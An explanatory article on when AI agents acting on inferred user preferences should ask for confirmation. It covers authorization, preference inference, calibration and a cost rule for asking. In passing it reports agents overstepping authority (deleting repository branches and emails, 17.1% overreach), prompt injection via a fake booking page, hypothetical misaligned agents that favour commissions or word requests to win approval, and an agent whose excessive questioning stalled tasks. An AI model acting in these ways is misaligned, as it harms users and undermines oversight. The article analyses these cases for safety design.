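# User confirmation for AI agents that act on inferred preferences

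## What the agent infers, and what the user is asked to confirm

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. It may create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. This is close to the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People now let agents book travel, order goods, send messages and delete files. The user often gives few details, so the agent infers the rest from the user's past behaviour, the context or the choices of similar users.

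User confirmation is a check on such actions in which the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for the user to say yes or no. The agent's message is called a confirmation request. A confirmation requirement is a rule, set by a developer, a user, an organisation or a law, that makes this step compulsory for certain actions. The broader term is "human in the loop", which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an approach in which people keep the authority to decide by reviewing and approving actions before a system executes them. Researchers and developers disagree about how often an agent should have to ask and how much a "yes" is worth.

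### From a request to a tool call

An agent's language model produces text, so it needs tool calls to take actions such as buying a ticket. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as a flight number and a fare. Other software, usually the developer's, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or finishes.

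A confirmation can come between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. The developer's software can hold the call, show it to the user and run it only if the user approves, whether or not the model would have asked. The model can also ask the user directly by writing a question instead of a tool call. The two may look the same to the user, but only a pause in the software still works when the model's judgment is wrong. Developers cannot add this pause to every tool, because some, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's software normally receives the call only after it has finished.

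### Right about the preference, without permission

Suppose a user tells her assistant, "get me to the Lisbon conference." The assistant can read her email and calendar and charge her card. The conference runs from Wednesday to Friday. On past trips she flew out the evening before, took the cheapest fare, sat in an aisle seat and stayed within walking distance of the venue. The assistant chooses a Tuesday evening flight, a non-refundable fare of €240, an aisle seat and a hotel two streets from the conference. It is about to send the tool call that buys the ticket.

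Her instruction covers the destination and the purpose. The dates, fare type, seat and hotel are inferred preferences, which are conclusions the assistant draws about what she wants without being told. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical account of assistants that accompany a person all day, stresses that an agent can only estimate the user's condition, not observe it directly. A run of cheap fares may mean that she is thrifty, or that she was sure of those trips and is less sure of this one.

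Authorization is what the user has permitted, which may be narrower than what she would like. Dias Ferreira describes a mandate as an authorization that sets out what an agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. Access to the user's card doesn't show which flights she has authorized, since the card would pay for a flight to anywhere. An action that goes beyond what she authorized is overreach, even if the agent was trying to help. Security researchers use a related term, the authorization–execution gap, which *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes as the difference between what a person intended to authorize and what the agent executed.

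So the assistant could be right about every detail of the trip and still have no permission to buy. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, measured how often people make this distinction. Fifteen annotators read short cases about clothing purchases and hotel bookings as if they were the customer, and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. In the most favourable version of each case, the item suited the customer, the product information answered her known concern, the price was normal and she could undo the purchase. Annotators still withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. In 33 of those 37, they wanted the agent to confirm first, so they had no objection to the product. When the item was a poor match for the customer's taste, 29% of judgments still allowed the agent to buy it without asking.

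The fifteen participants were playing a role and agreed only weakly with one another, so the results are limited evidence of what buyers would do with their own money. But the direction of the results is consistent with a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks and only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase.

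The non-refundable fare makes the Lisbon case harder. Shimizu and colleagues also gave their cases to sixteen AI models and varied the user's standing instruction, from buying only when certain to buying the best match. The models held back from a non-refundable hotel booking 81% of the time under the most cautious wording and 10% of the time under the most permissive, so whether users kept a say over money they could not recover depended largely on how they phrased the request.

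How strictly an agent should read an instruction is debatable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the company's coding agent that treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the assistant needs approval for the date, the fare and the hotel. People can be more lenient. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students judge pairs of scenarios that differed only in what the user had asked for. In one pair, an agent is about to move a calendar entry, either because the user told it to or after she had asked only for a report on conflicts. Across twelve such pairs, the share of votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% when the user had asked for the action to 52.8% when she had not, still a slight majority. When ten AI models judged the same pairs, their willingness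 to act fell by between 78 and 100 percentage points. Three students are too few to settle how strict an agent should be, but their votes suggest that requiring explicit permission for everything would stop some actions that users regard as part of the job.

### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

An agent may stop to ask because it lacks information or because it lacks permission. "Are you also attending the Tuesday workshop?" asks for a fact, while "May I buy this €240 non-refundable ticket?" asks for permission, which can be necessary even when the agent has all the relevant facts. Pochampally describes a user who wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where she can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable interpretation of her request. The agent should ask before permanently deleting the same image, even though it isn't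 missing any facts.

When a user supplies a detail the agent asked for, the agent still needs separate approval to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, enforces this in software. If a customer wants to cancel an order and the agent asks why, the software records the reason but does not treat it as authorization. It then displays the exact action, with any consequences that need approval, and waits for the customer to confirm. The confirmation is valid for one execution, and only if the action has not changed. In the ticket example, a user who answers "aisle, please" has not agreed to buy, and approval of a €240 fare lapses if the fare rises to €290 before the purchase.

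Agents create problems for themselves when they ask for permission and a missing fact in the same question. In Pochampally's tests, every time an agent stopped to ask a question, it received a plain go-ahead. This reply resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions but was much less reliable for questions that also asked for a missing fact. For example, answering yes to "Shall I book the flight, and do you want the early or the late one?" doesn't tell the agent which flight to book.

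### When the user confirms

The most direct approach is for the agent to ask for confirmation before each action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, worked partly in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Operator asked the user to confirm before it took actions with real-world consequences, required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk operations. With confirmation before each action, the traveller would get one request for the flight, one for the hotel and perhaps one for the seat. Each request would show her the final details but would also interrupt her.

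In plan approval, the user confirms a whole sequence of steps at once, before the first step runs. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a version called Plan Mode, in which the user can edit the plan before approving it and can still intervene later. If the traveller sees the whole trip in one plan, they might notice that the flight lands on Tuesday but the hotel booking starts on Wednesday, an error they could easily miss if asked to confirm each booking separately. But the user approves the plan before the agent has done the work, and fares and rooms can change between approval and purchase.

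The agent can also do all the preparation and leave the final step to the user. Shimizu and colleagues describe shopping as a ladder from recommendation through shortlist, cart and checkout to purchase, and an assistant could stop at checkout. This suits a task where all the risk lies in the last step. It protects the traveller less if the assistant has already sent her passport number to a hotel.

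With a standing rule, the user decides before the task begins whether to allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require approval each time. In Anthropic's example, the user always lets the agent read her calendar but requires approval before it sends anyone an invitation. Such rules are harder to write than they look. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study whose participants chose between "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never" for a series of situations. These included a fee under $40 that the assistant had to pay to finish something the user had requested, and an optional travel add-on that the assistant predicted would make the trip smoother. A rule based on the amount alone could allow both, even though only the fee was needed for the user's request.

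### Why the purchase may be unwanted

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and all of them apply to buying the ticket. The simplest is an honest mistake, such as reading the dates from last year's conference page or thinking a non-refundable fare is flexible.

Excess initiative is harder to spot, because the agent has understood the goal and is working towards it. For example, the assistant might cancel a medical appointment on Tuesday afternoon to make room for the flight. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes cases where an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and where another tried to alter the structure of a live database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested for this behaviour on harmless requests. When the prompt spelled out what the user had authorized, Anthropic's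 coding agent Claude Code never went beyond it. When the same scenarios omitted that statement, as most travellers' requests for a flight would, the agent exceeded its authorization in 17.1% of cases.

The instruction may also come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. A fake conference page could steer the assistant to a fraudulent booking site.

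Lastly, the agent may have goals of its own. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an agent pursues and what its user or developer wants it to pursue. Bengio and colleagues add that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. For example, an assistant that favours fares on which its developer earns commission puts the developer's interests ahead of the traveller's. A subtler case would be an assistant that was rewarded in training for completed bookings, and so buys early and avoids asking questions to which the user might say no. Anthropic wrote in its post that it did not then see misaligned models in practice, though it tests each one. The Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, expresses more concern and counts AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing.

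The traveller can stop the purchase in all of these cases by saying no, but how likely she is to do so varies. She can quickly catch an honest mistake if the request shows the wrong dates, but a hijacked or misaligned agent might word the request to win her approval. Anthropic protects its automated reviewer from the same danger by removing the agent's own explanations from what the reviewer reads.

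### The dispute over requiring confirmation

On one view, possible misalignment is reason enough to require confirmation. If an agent may be pursuing something other than the user's interest, its judgment that it doesn't need to ask carries little weight, and someone else has to make the decision. An agent made this worry concrete in February 2026 when it deleted a user's emails.

However, an assistant that always asks for confirmation returns every transaction to the user who wanted to delegate it. According to the Singapore Consensus, it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as chains of actions grow longer. Stopping can also do damage. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an assistant that may pay a holding deposit on a rental flat, which the user forfeits if the application falls through. When the assistant's exchange with the letting agency's agent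 breaks down, the system logs the event and halts, leaving the user to bear the outcome. People who put most weight on such losses want an agent to ask only when the expected harm of acting wrongly exceeds the burden of asking.

Another complaint is that approvals give false assurance. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that over time they stop paying close attention, a decline known as approval fatigue. The programmer Simon Willison considers it clear that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. The 93% figure does not by itself show inattention, because an attentive reviewer would approve just as often if 93% of the actions were fine. The relevant measure is the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions that a reviewer rejects. Fatigue is also an argument against frequent prompts, and a much weaker one against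 a single question about a non-refundable ticket.

These positions rest on facts that are still changing. The Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so how often an agent should ask would depend on its record. The paper also cites measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often. An agent's record also depends on how it was tested. Qu and colleagues recorded overreach by Claude Code only when prompts did not spell out the user's authorization.

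## Estimating how well the agent knows what the user wants

To choose between asking the user and acting on a guess, someone has to estimate how likely the guess is to be right.

The assistant booking the Lisbon trip can use four kinds of evidence. The traveller may have stated a wish, such as "aisle, please". The assistant may have notes from earlier conversations, for example that she dislikes early starts. Her past bookings show what she chose when she had, or seemed to have, alternatives. If the assistant has little information about her, it can also use what similar travellers chose. All of this evidence is indirect, even the stated wish, because she may have asked for an aisle seat in a year when she had a bad knee.

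### From past choices to a probability

Researchers often infer preferences with a model in which people usually pick what they value most but sometimes slip. The probability that a person picks option a is proportional to exp(βU(a)):

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b.

U(a) is the value of option a to that person, and β measures how closely her choices follow her values. She picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes this kind of choosing as noisily rational.

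Suppose the traveller had an aisle seat on nine of her last ten flights. Before looking at the record, the assistant treats every aisle-seat rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After the ten flights, the estimated chance of an aisle seat on her next flight is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 10/12, or 83%. Ten flights is a small sample, so the range of plausible rates is wide. There is a 95% chance that her true rate is between about 59% and 98%.

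If the only alternative is a window seat, 10/12 means odds of 5 to 1, so β times the difference in value equals ln 5, or about 1.6. The record determines only that product, so she may care a lot about the aisle and book carelessly, or care slightly and book carefully. A wrong guess would spoil the flight in the first case but hardly matter in the second. Choices at different prices help to separate β from the difference in value. If she pays €10 extra for an aisle seat but not €30, the aisle is probably worth between €10 and €30 to her.

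Suppose her employer's travel office picked the seats. The same ten flights would then reflect the office's habits, and the estimate of her own taste would drop back to 50%. If the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the office picked them, its estimate becomes 0.7 × 83% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 73%. More flights of the same kind would not remove the doubt, since the office could book a long run of aisle seats as easily as she could.

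### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by what she wants and by a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. The aisle seats therefore fit a traveller who likes the aisle and chooses well, one who hates the aisle and reliably picks what she hates, or one who wants nothing in particular and acts from habit. The proof assumes the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing more of her behaviour would not solve the problem.

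Armstrong and Mindermann argue that assuming the simplest explanation is probably right doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, absurd explanations, such as a person who wants nothing, are among the simplest, and a person with exactly reversed wants and a reversed planner is about as simple as the sensible account. This part of their argument is less formal, because program lengths depend on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

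The exp(βU) model avoids the problem by assuming that mistakes are random. When they are systematic, its estimates go wrong. For example, a traveller who always forgets to book early, and so pays high fares, will look like someone who doesn't mind the price. People can read each other's wishes because they share assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake, and an agent's developer has to build in such assumptions too. Asking the traveller which seat she likes requires assuming that she knows and will answer truthfully, but that is far easier to accept than the assumption that nobody else chose her seats.

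### What months of records add

The theorem leaves open how well agents with ordinary built-in assumptions do in practice. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days, along with each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They had 54 language models predict the answers. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. With the full log they averaged 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. Adding a personal profile raised the average by another 3.5 points. Even when the models also received a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 73.2% right.

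Real use could be harder than this, because about half the events in each log are synthetic and the researchers planted clues to people's preferences in them. When they removed the synthetic events, the accuracy of four models working from the log fell by 2 to 11 points.

Knowledge of one part of a person's life also transfers imperfectly to another. Removing leisure entries from the logs lowered the scores of three GPT-5 models on questions about leisure by an average of 12.8 points, even though the logs still contained everything else about the person. An assistant with years of someone's restaurant bookings may still know little about how she likes to fly.

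### Preferences the user has not formed yet

Users sometimes have no preference for an agent to infer. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may have no preference about tread depth because she doesn't know that it matters. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of the cases where people asked for them, and explanations did so in 75%.

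The same researchers built CoShop, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. Each shopper stands for a real person, and the agent succeeds only if the shopper picks the last item that person bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 94.3% of cases when it received the full list of preferences at the start, and in 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. When they had to learn preferences this way, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category, and the best result for books was 20%.

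Exact matching counts even a nearly identical sweater as a failure, but this can't explain the fall because the 94.3% was scored the same way. The agents asked plenty of questions and almost never explained anything. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had already clearly said. Access to the person's purchase history didn't help the two models that received it. GPT-4.1 mini got 34% on clothing with the history and 42% without. These models are several releases old, and newer ones may explain more.

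Preferences can also emerge or soften during a task. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark with 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios, tests preferences that the user holds but hasn't mentioned, those she is flexible about, those that no available option can satisfy, and those that arise only when the agent mentions something. For example, a traveller might realise that she needs checked luggage only when she sees a fare that includes it. In the shopping scenarios, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, but between 0.09 and 0.30 on those that arose during the task. The low scores are based on only about 35 preferences, and the simulated user didn't reveal a preference unless the agent named the exact feature. In the travel scenarios, preferences that no option could satisfy were about as hard as those that arose during the task.

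Telling a model to think about uncertainty does not reliably solve this. *ACCORD* tested an instruction to declare, before each step, whether there was a doubt worth raising with the user. GPT and Claude models behaved much as before, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

### Preferences that have changed

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how often ordinary events change what people want. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated six preferences before and after experiences they had planned. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants had picked preferences they thought the experience might affect, so the figure doesn't apply to preferences in general.

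The researchers then wrote six-month conversation histories in which a life event changes a simulated user's preference, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, a woman who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The best of 25 models chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they picked the reply that fitted the old preference 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong options. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on stable ones, which means much of the difficulty is unrelated to change.

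In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on whether to ask, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, respectively. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. Asking the user a short question after a new job or a new baby may therefore help more than a better search of past conversations.

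People seem to want an agent to check with them when their preference is uncertain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose the reply they preferred. When the user's preference was settled, 90.4% of choices went to a reply that simply acted on it. When the preference had become uncertain, only 8.5% did, and most of the rest went to replies that checked, asked for more information or offered alternatives. Eight models gave a suitable reply in 83.1% of settled cases but only 36.9% of uncertain ones, where they usually acted on the old preference. The same models could usually recognise a suitable reply in the uncertain cases, picking one 82.4% of the time when given four ready-made replies to choose from.

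### Attitudes to risk

Two people can want the same things, agree on the odds and still choose differently. In an example from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), Nate and Kate each choose between a restaurant where they have a 50% chance of getting a table and a duller one where they are certain to get one. Both would much rather eat at the first, but only Nate takes the chance.

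The traveller's choice of fare raises the same problem. Suppose a refundable ticket costs €320, a non-refundable one costs €240, and there is a 20% chance she will cancel. The refundable ticket costs her 0.8 × €320 = €256 on average, so the non-refundable one is €16 cheaper on average, but it leaves her a 20% chance of paying €240 for nothing. The agent can't be sure from her past cheap fares how she feels about that risk.

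Standard decision theory ranks options by expected utility, the average value of their outcomes weighted by probability. Many people's choices do not fit any such ranking. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If U(x) is the value a person places on x, this preference implies that 0.11 U($1m) is greater than 0.10 U($5m) + 0.01 U($0). Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, which implies the opposite inequality. An agent that models both choices with a single U will therefore predict at least one of them incorrectly.

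Asking users about hypothetical gambles is a poor way to learn their attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes disagree. They also question whether an agent should always adopt its user's attitude to risk. An agent that acts as a personal representative arguably should, but the developer of an off-the-shelf tool might limit how much risk the tool takes for any user. Such a limit is easier to defend when the agent is making a non-refundable purchase for a user whose attitude to risk is unknown.

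### Preferences the agent has influenced

Suppose the assistant now books an aisle seat by default on 30 more flights and the traveller never objects. Her record is then 39 out of 40, and the estimate rises to 40/42, or 95%, although she has made no new choices. She may be content, or she may not have noticed that she could change the seat.

Influence is often useful. In the sweater study, people needed examples and explanations before they could say what they wanted. Influence becomes a problem when the agent steers someone towards choices that serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann propose a similar definition, in which an agent overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts very poorly by the standard of what she wants. But applying the definition requires knowing what she wants, which is the problem it was meant to help with. A developer can at least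 record which choices followed a default or a recommendation and give them less weight than choices the user made unprompted.

### When the agent is confident

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell a good answer from a bad one.

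Evidence is mixed on how well models' confidence matches their accuracy on general questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that are now old. On average, they reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34.2%, but it was actually 9.6%. Some later models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two gave more accurate probabilities than the human tester.

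Predicting how individual users will react is a different task. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could predict if readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. An untuned model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.6% of the time. Its average confidence was 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so high confidence was almost no help in telling which predictions were right. Predictions based on a count of each reader's past likes were right 59.0% of the time. Since 61% of all reactions were likes, always answering "like" would probably have beaten both.

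Training on the reactions of 3,247 other readers raised the model's accuracy to 75.8% and cut the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 20 percentage points to less than one. A model can therefore be well calibrated about users, at least where the developer has thousands of real outcomes from the same task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models' average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 while the share of recommended items that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%.

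### What to measure before trusting "95% sure"

An assessor should first establish what a confidence figure refers to. Based on the traveller's original ten flights, there is a 99% chance that she takes the aisle more often than not and an 83% chance that she takes it next time. An assistant could quote either figure. If it is 95% sure of the date, fare, seat and hotel individually, the chance that all four are right is about 81%, assuming that the errors are independent. In the travel scenarios of *ACCORD*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average preference score of 81% but satisfied every preference in only 21% of tasks.

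The assessor then needs a set of cases in which the agent was about 95% sure and the user chose freely, ideally with the options in random order and no default. The share of correct predictions in that set estimates the agent's true success rate at that level of confidence. Even if every prediction is correct, the set must contain at least 59 cases to rule out a true rate below 95% at the usual 5% significance level. The baseline should be a simple count of the user's past choices, since this predicted better than a language model in Luxembourg.

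Evaluators should report results by user and by type of action, with separate figures for people whose circumstances have recently changed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could predict when someone would want help, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. One model scored 70.5% when they pooled all the cases, but 45.1% when they scored each user separately and took the average, because a few people with long records dominated the pool. The higher figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would work for a new user.

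The assessor should also check whether the agent acts on its own estimate, because *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) cautions that a model's reported uncertainty may not match what it does. This means comparing how often the agent goes ahead at 95% confidence and at 60%. If the two rates are the same, the estimate does not affect the agent's behaviour, however well calibrated it is.

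## Calculating when a question is worth its cost

An assistant that is 95% sure its user wants a particular flight still has to decide whether a 5% chance of being wrong justifies asking her before booking. That depends on how much a wrong ticket would cost her, how much the right one is worth to her, and how much trouble the question would cause.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this choice as a comparison of expected utilities. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It then waited, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit.

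Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if she doesn't. For acting, the expected utility is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not. In those two cases, asking is worth 0.9 and 0.6, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8. Doing nothing is then best when p is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 86%, and acting is best above 86%.

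These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers her more when she is concentrating on other work, so the assistant should be surer before it opens one. If she is in a hurry, missing out on help is worse for her, and the assistant should step in at a lower probability. LookOut's users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the method to any number of options, with a possible switch point wherever two options' lines cross. If a question is annoying enough, the line for asking is never the highest, and the assistant should go straight from doing nothing to acting as p rises.

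An unsure assistant can also do less of the task. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Microsoft similarly advises developers to clear up the ambiguity or "gracefully degrade" the service when the system is uncertain about a user's goals. For the Lisbon trip, the assistant could stop at checkout.

### A rule for confirmation requests

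Horvitz gave asking a single value for each case, which hides what happens if the user answers wrongly. A rule for confirmation needs to separate the parts:

- p is the chance that the user wants the action.
- G is her gain if she wants it and the agent does it.
- L is her loss if she doesn't want it and the agent does it.
- c is the cost of asking.
- d is the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions she rejects.
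- r is the false rejection rate, the share of wanted actions she rejects by mistake.

Acting without asking is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If the agent asks, a wanted action goes ahead with probability 1 − r and an unwanted one with probability 1 − d, so asking is worth p(1 − r)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking beats acting when:

(1 − p)dL > c + prG

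The left side is the loss that the question prevents on average. The right side is the burden of the interruption plus the value of good actions that the user mistakenly rejects.

For illustration, assume that a non-refundable ticket to Lisbon costs $400, all of which the traveller loses if she doesn't want it. The agent has a 95% chance of being right that she wants it (p = 0.95), asking costs $1 (c = $1), and the reviewer catches every wrong ticket (r = 0). Buying without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × $400 = $20, so the question is worth its cost. With the same p, c and r, asking is worthwhile whenever the loss L from a wrong purchase is more than $20, because 0.05 × L is then more than $1.

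Real reviewers can miss most mistakes. Paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a coding study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that catch rate, asking is worth its cost only if 0.05 × 0.136 × L exceeds $1, which requires L to be above about $147. The traveller may read a flight request more carefully than a tester reads a shell command, so the table also includes a catch rate of 50%.

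| Catch rate | Asking pays when L exceeds | Expected loss left after asking, $400 ticket | Net benefit of asking, $400 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $0 | $19.00 |
| 50% | $40 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| 13.6% | $147 | $17.28 | $1.72 |

In the bottom row, the question is worth asking but prevents only $2.72 of the $20 expected loss. A developer who checked only whether the inequality held would keep the prompt and might think the problem was solved.

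Mistaken rejections can matter more than the interruption. Suppose a good ticket is worth $100 to the traveller and a confusing request leads her to reject 5% of good tickets. This adds 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.75 to the cost of asking. The threshold for L rises from $20 to $115 with a perfect catch rate, and from $147 to about $846 with a catch rate of 13.6%. At the lower catch rate, the question about the $400 ticket would do more harm than good. If she could book the same flight a minute later, though, a mistaken rejection would only delay her.

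The less carefully people review requests, the less an agent gains by asking, so the rule more often tells it to act alone. With L = $400 and r = 0, the assistant could skip the question only above 99.75% confidence if the traveller caught every error, but above about 98.2% if she caught 13.6% of them. Her inattention doesn't make the purchase any safer, so the developer should also compare asking and acting alone with doing nothing, which is worth zero here. At the 13.6% catch rate, asking is worth 0.95G − $18.28, so if having the assistant buy the ticket is worth less than about $19 to her, she would do better to buy it herself.

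The inequality also leaves out permission, which the assistant may lack no matter how high p is. In *Proactive Service Agents*, only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change what the agent is allowed to do.

### Choosing which question to ask

A yes-or-no request can only stop a bad purchase, while a question such as "Tuesday evening or Wednesday morning?" may also lead to a better one. If the answer lets the assistant buy the right ticket instead of the wrong one, each caught error avoids L and gains G, so the left side of the inequality becomes (1 − p)d(L + G).

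Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a general version of this calculation for language models. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely answers, updates the probabilities for each answer, and works out how good its best action would then be. The question's value is the average improvement over acting now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

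The value-of-information method differs from a fixed instruction to ask whenever confidence is below, say, 90%, because the value of asking depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on guessing an animal, worth 1 point, diagnosing a disease, worth 10, choosing flights, and shopping online. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing tasks, the best alternative was a 90% confidence threshold when each question deducted 0.01 points and a 50% threshold when it deducted 0.10.

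At the two highest costs, however, the method did worse than never asking. When each question cost 0.20 points, never asking scored 0 and the method scored −0.96, because the agent asked questions that weren't worth their cost. The calculation relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The rewards and costs were also fixed in advance, whereas a developer has to estimate them.

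### When several agents share one person

A question is harder to justify when other questions are waiting. If the traveller has one agent booking flights and another comparing laptops, an unnecessary question about her seat can delay an answer that the laptop agent needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person, who is only available some of the time and answers at most one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for the missing fact, work on other parts of its task, or ask.

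Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the traveller's seat preference is somewhere in her email, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the preference isn't in her email. After enough failures, asking her is a better choice than searching again.

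Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based on each task separately can always be optimal. They also find that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works. If a search succeeds in the meantime, the agent withdraws the question. Their scheduling method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules.

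The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it does not include d or r. It also applies only when the agent lacks facts, not permission.

### Placing checks in a long task

Arranging a trip may take dozens of actions, and one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of a task as another value-of-information problem, in which the agent accepts the burden of interrupting the user to reduce uncertainty before it continues. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to place such interruptions. In their checks, unlike the confirmation requests discussed so far, the user inspects steps that the agent has already carried out and then lets it continue.

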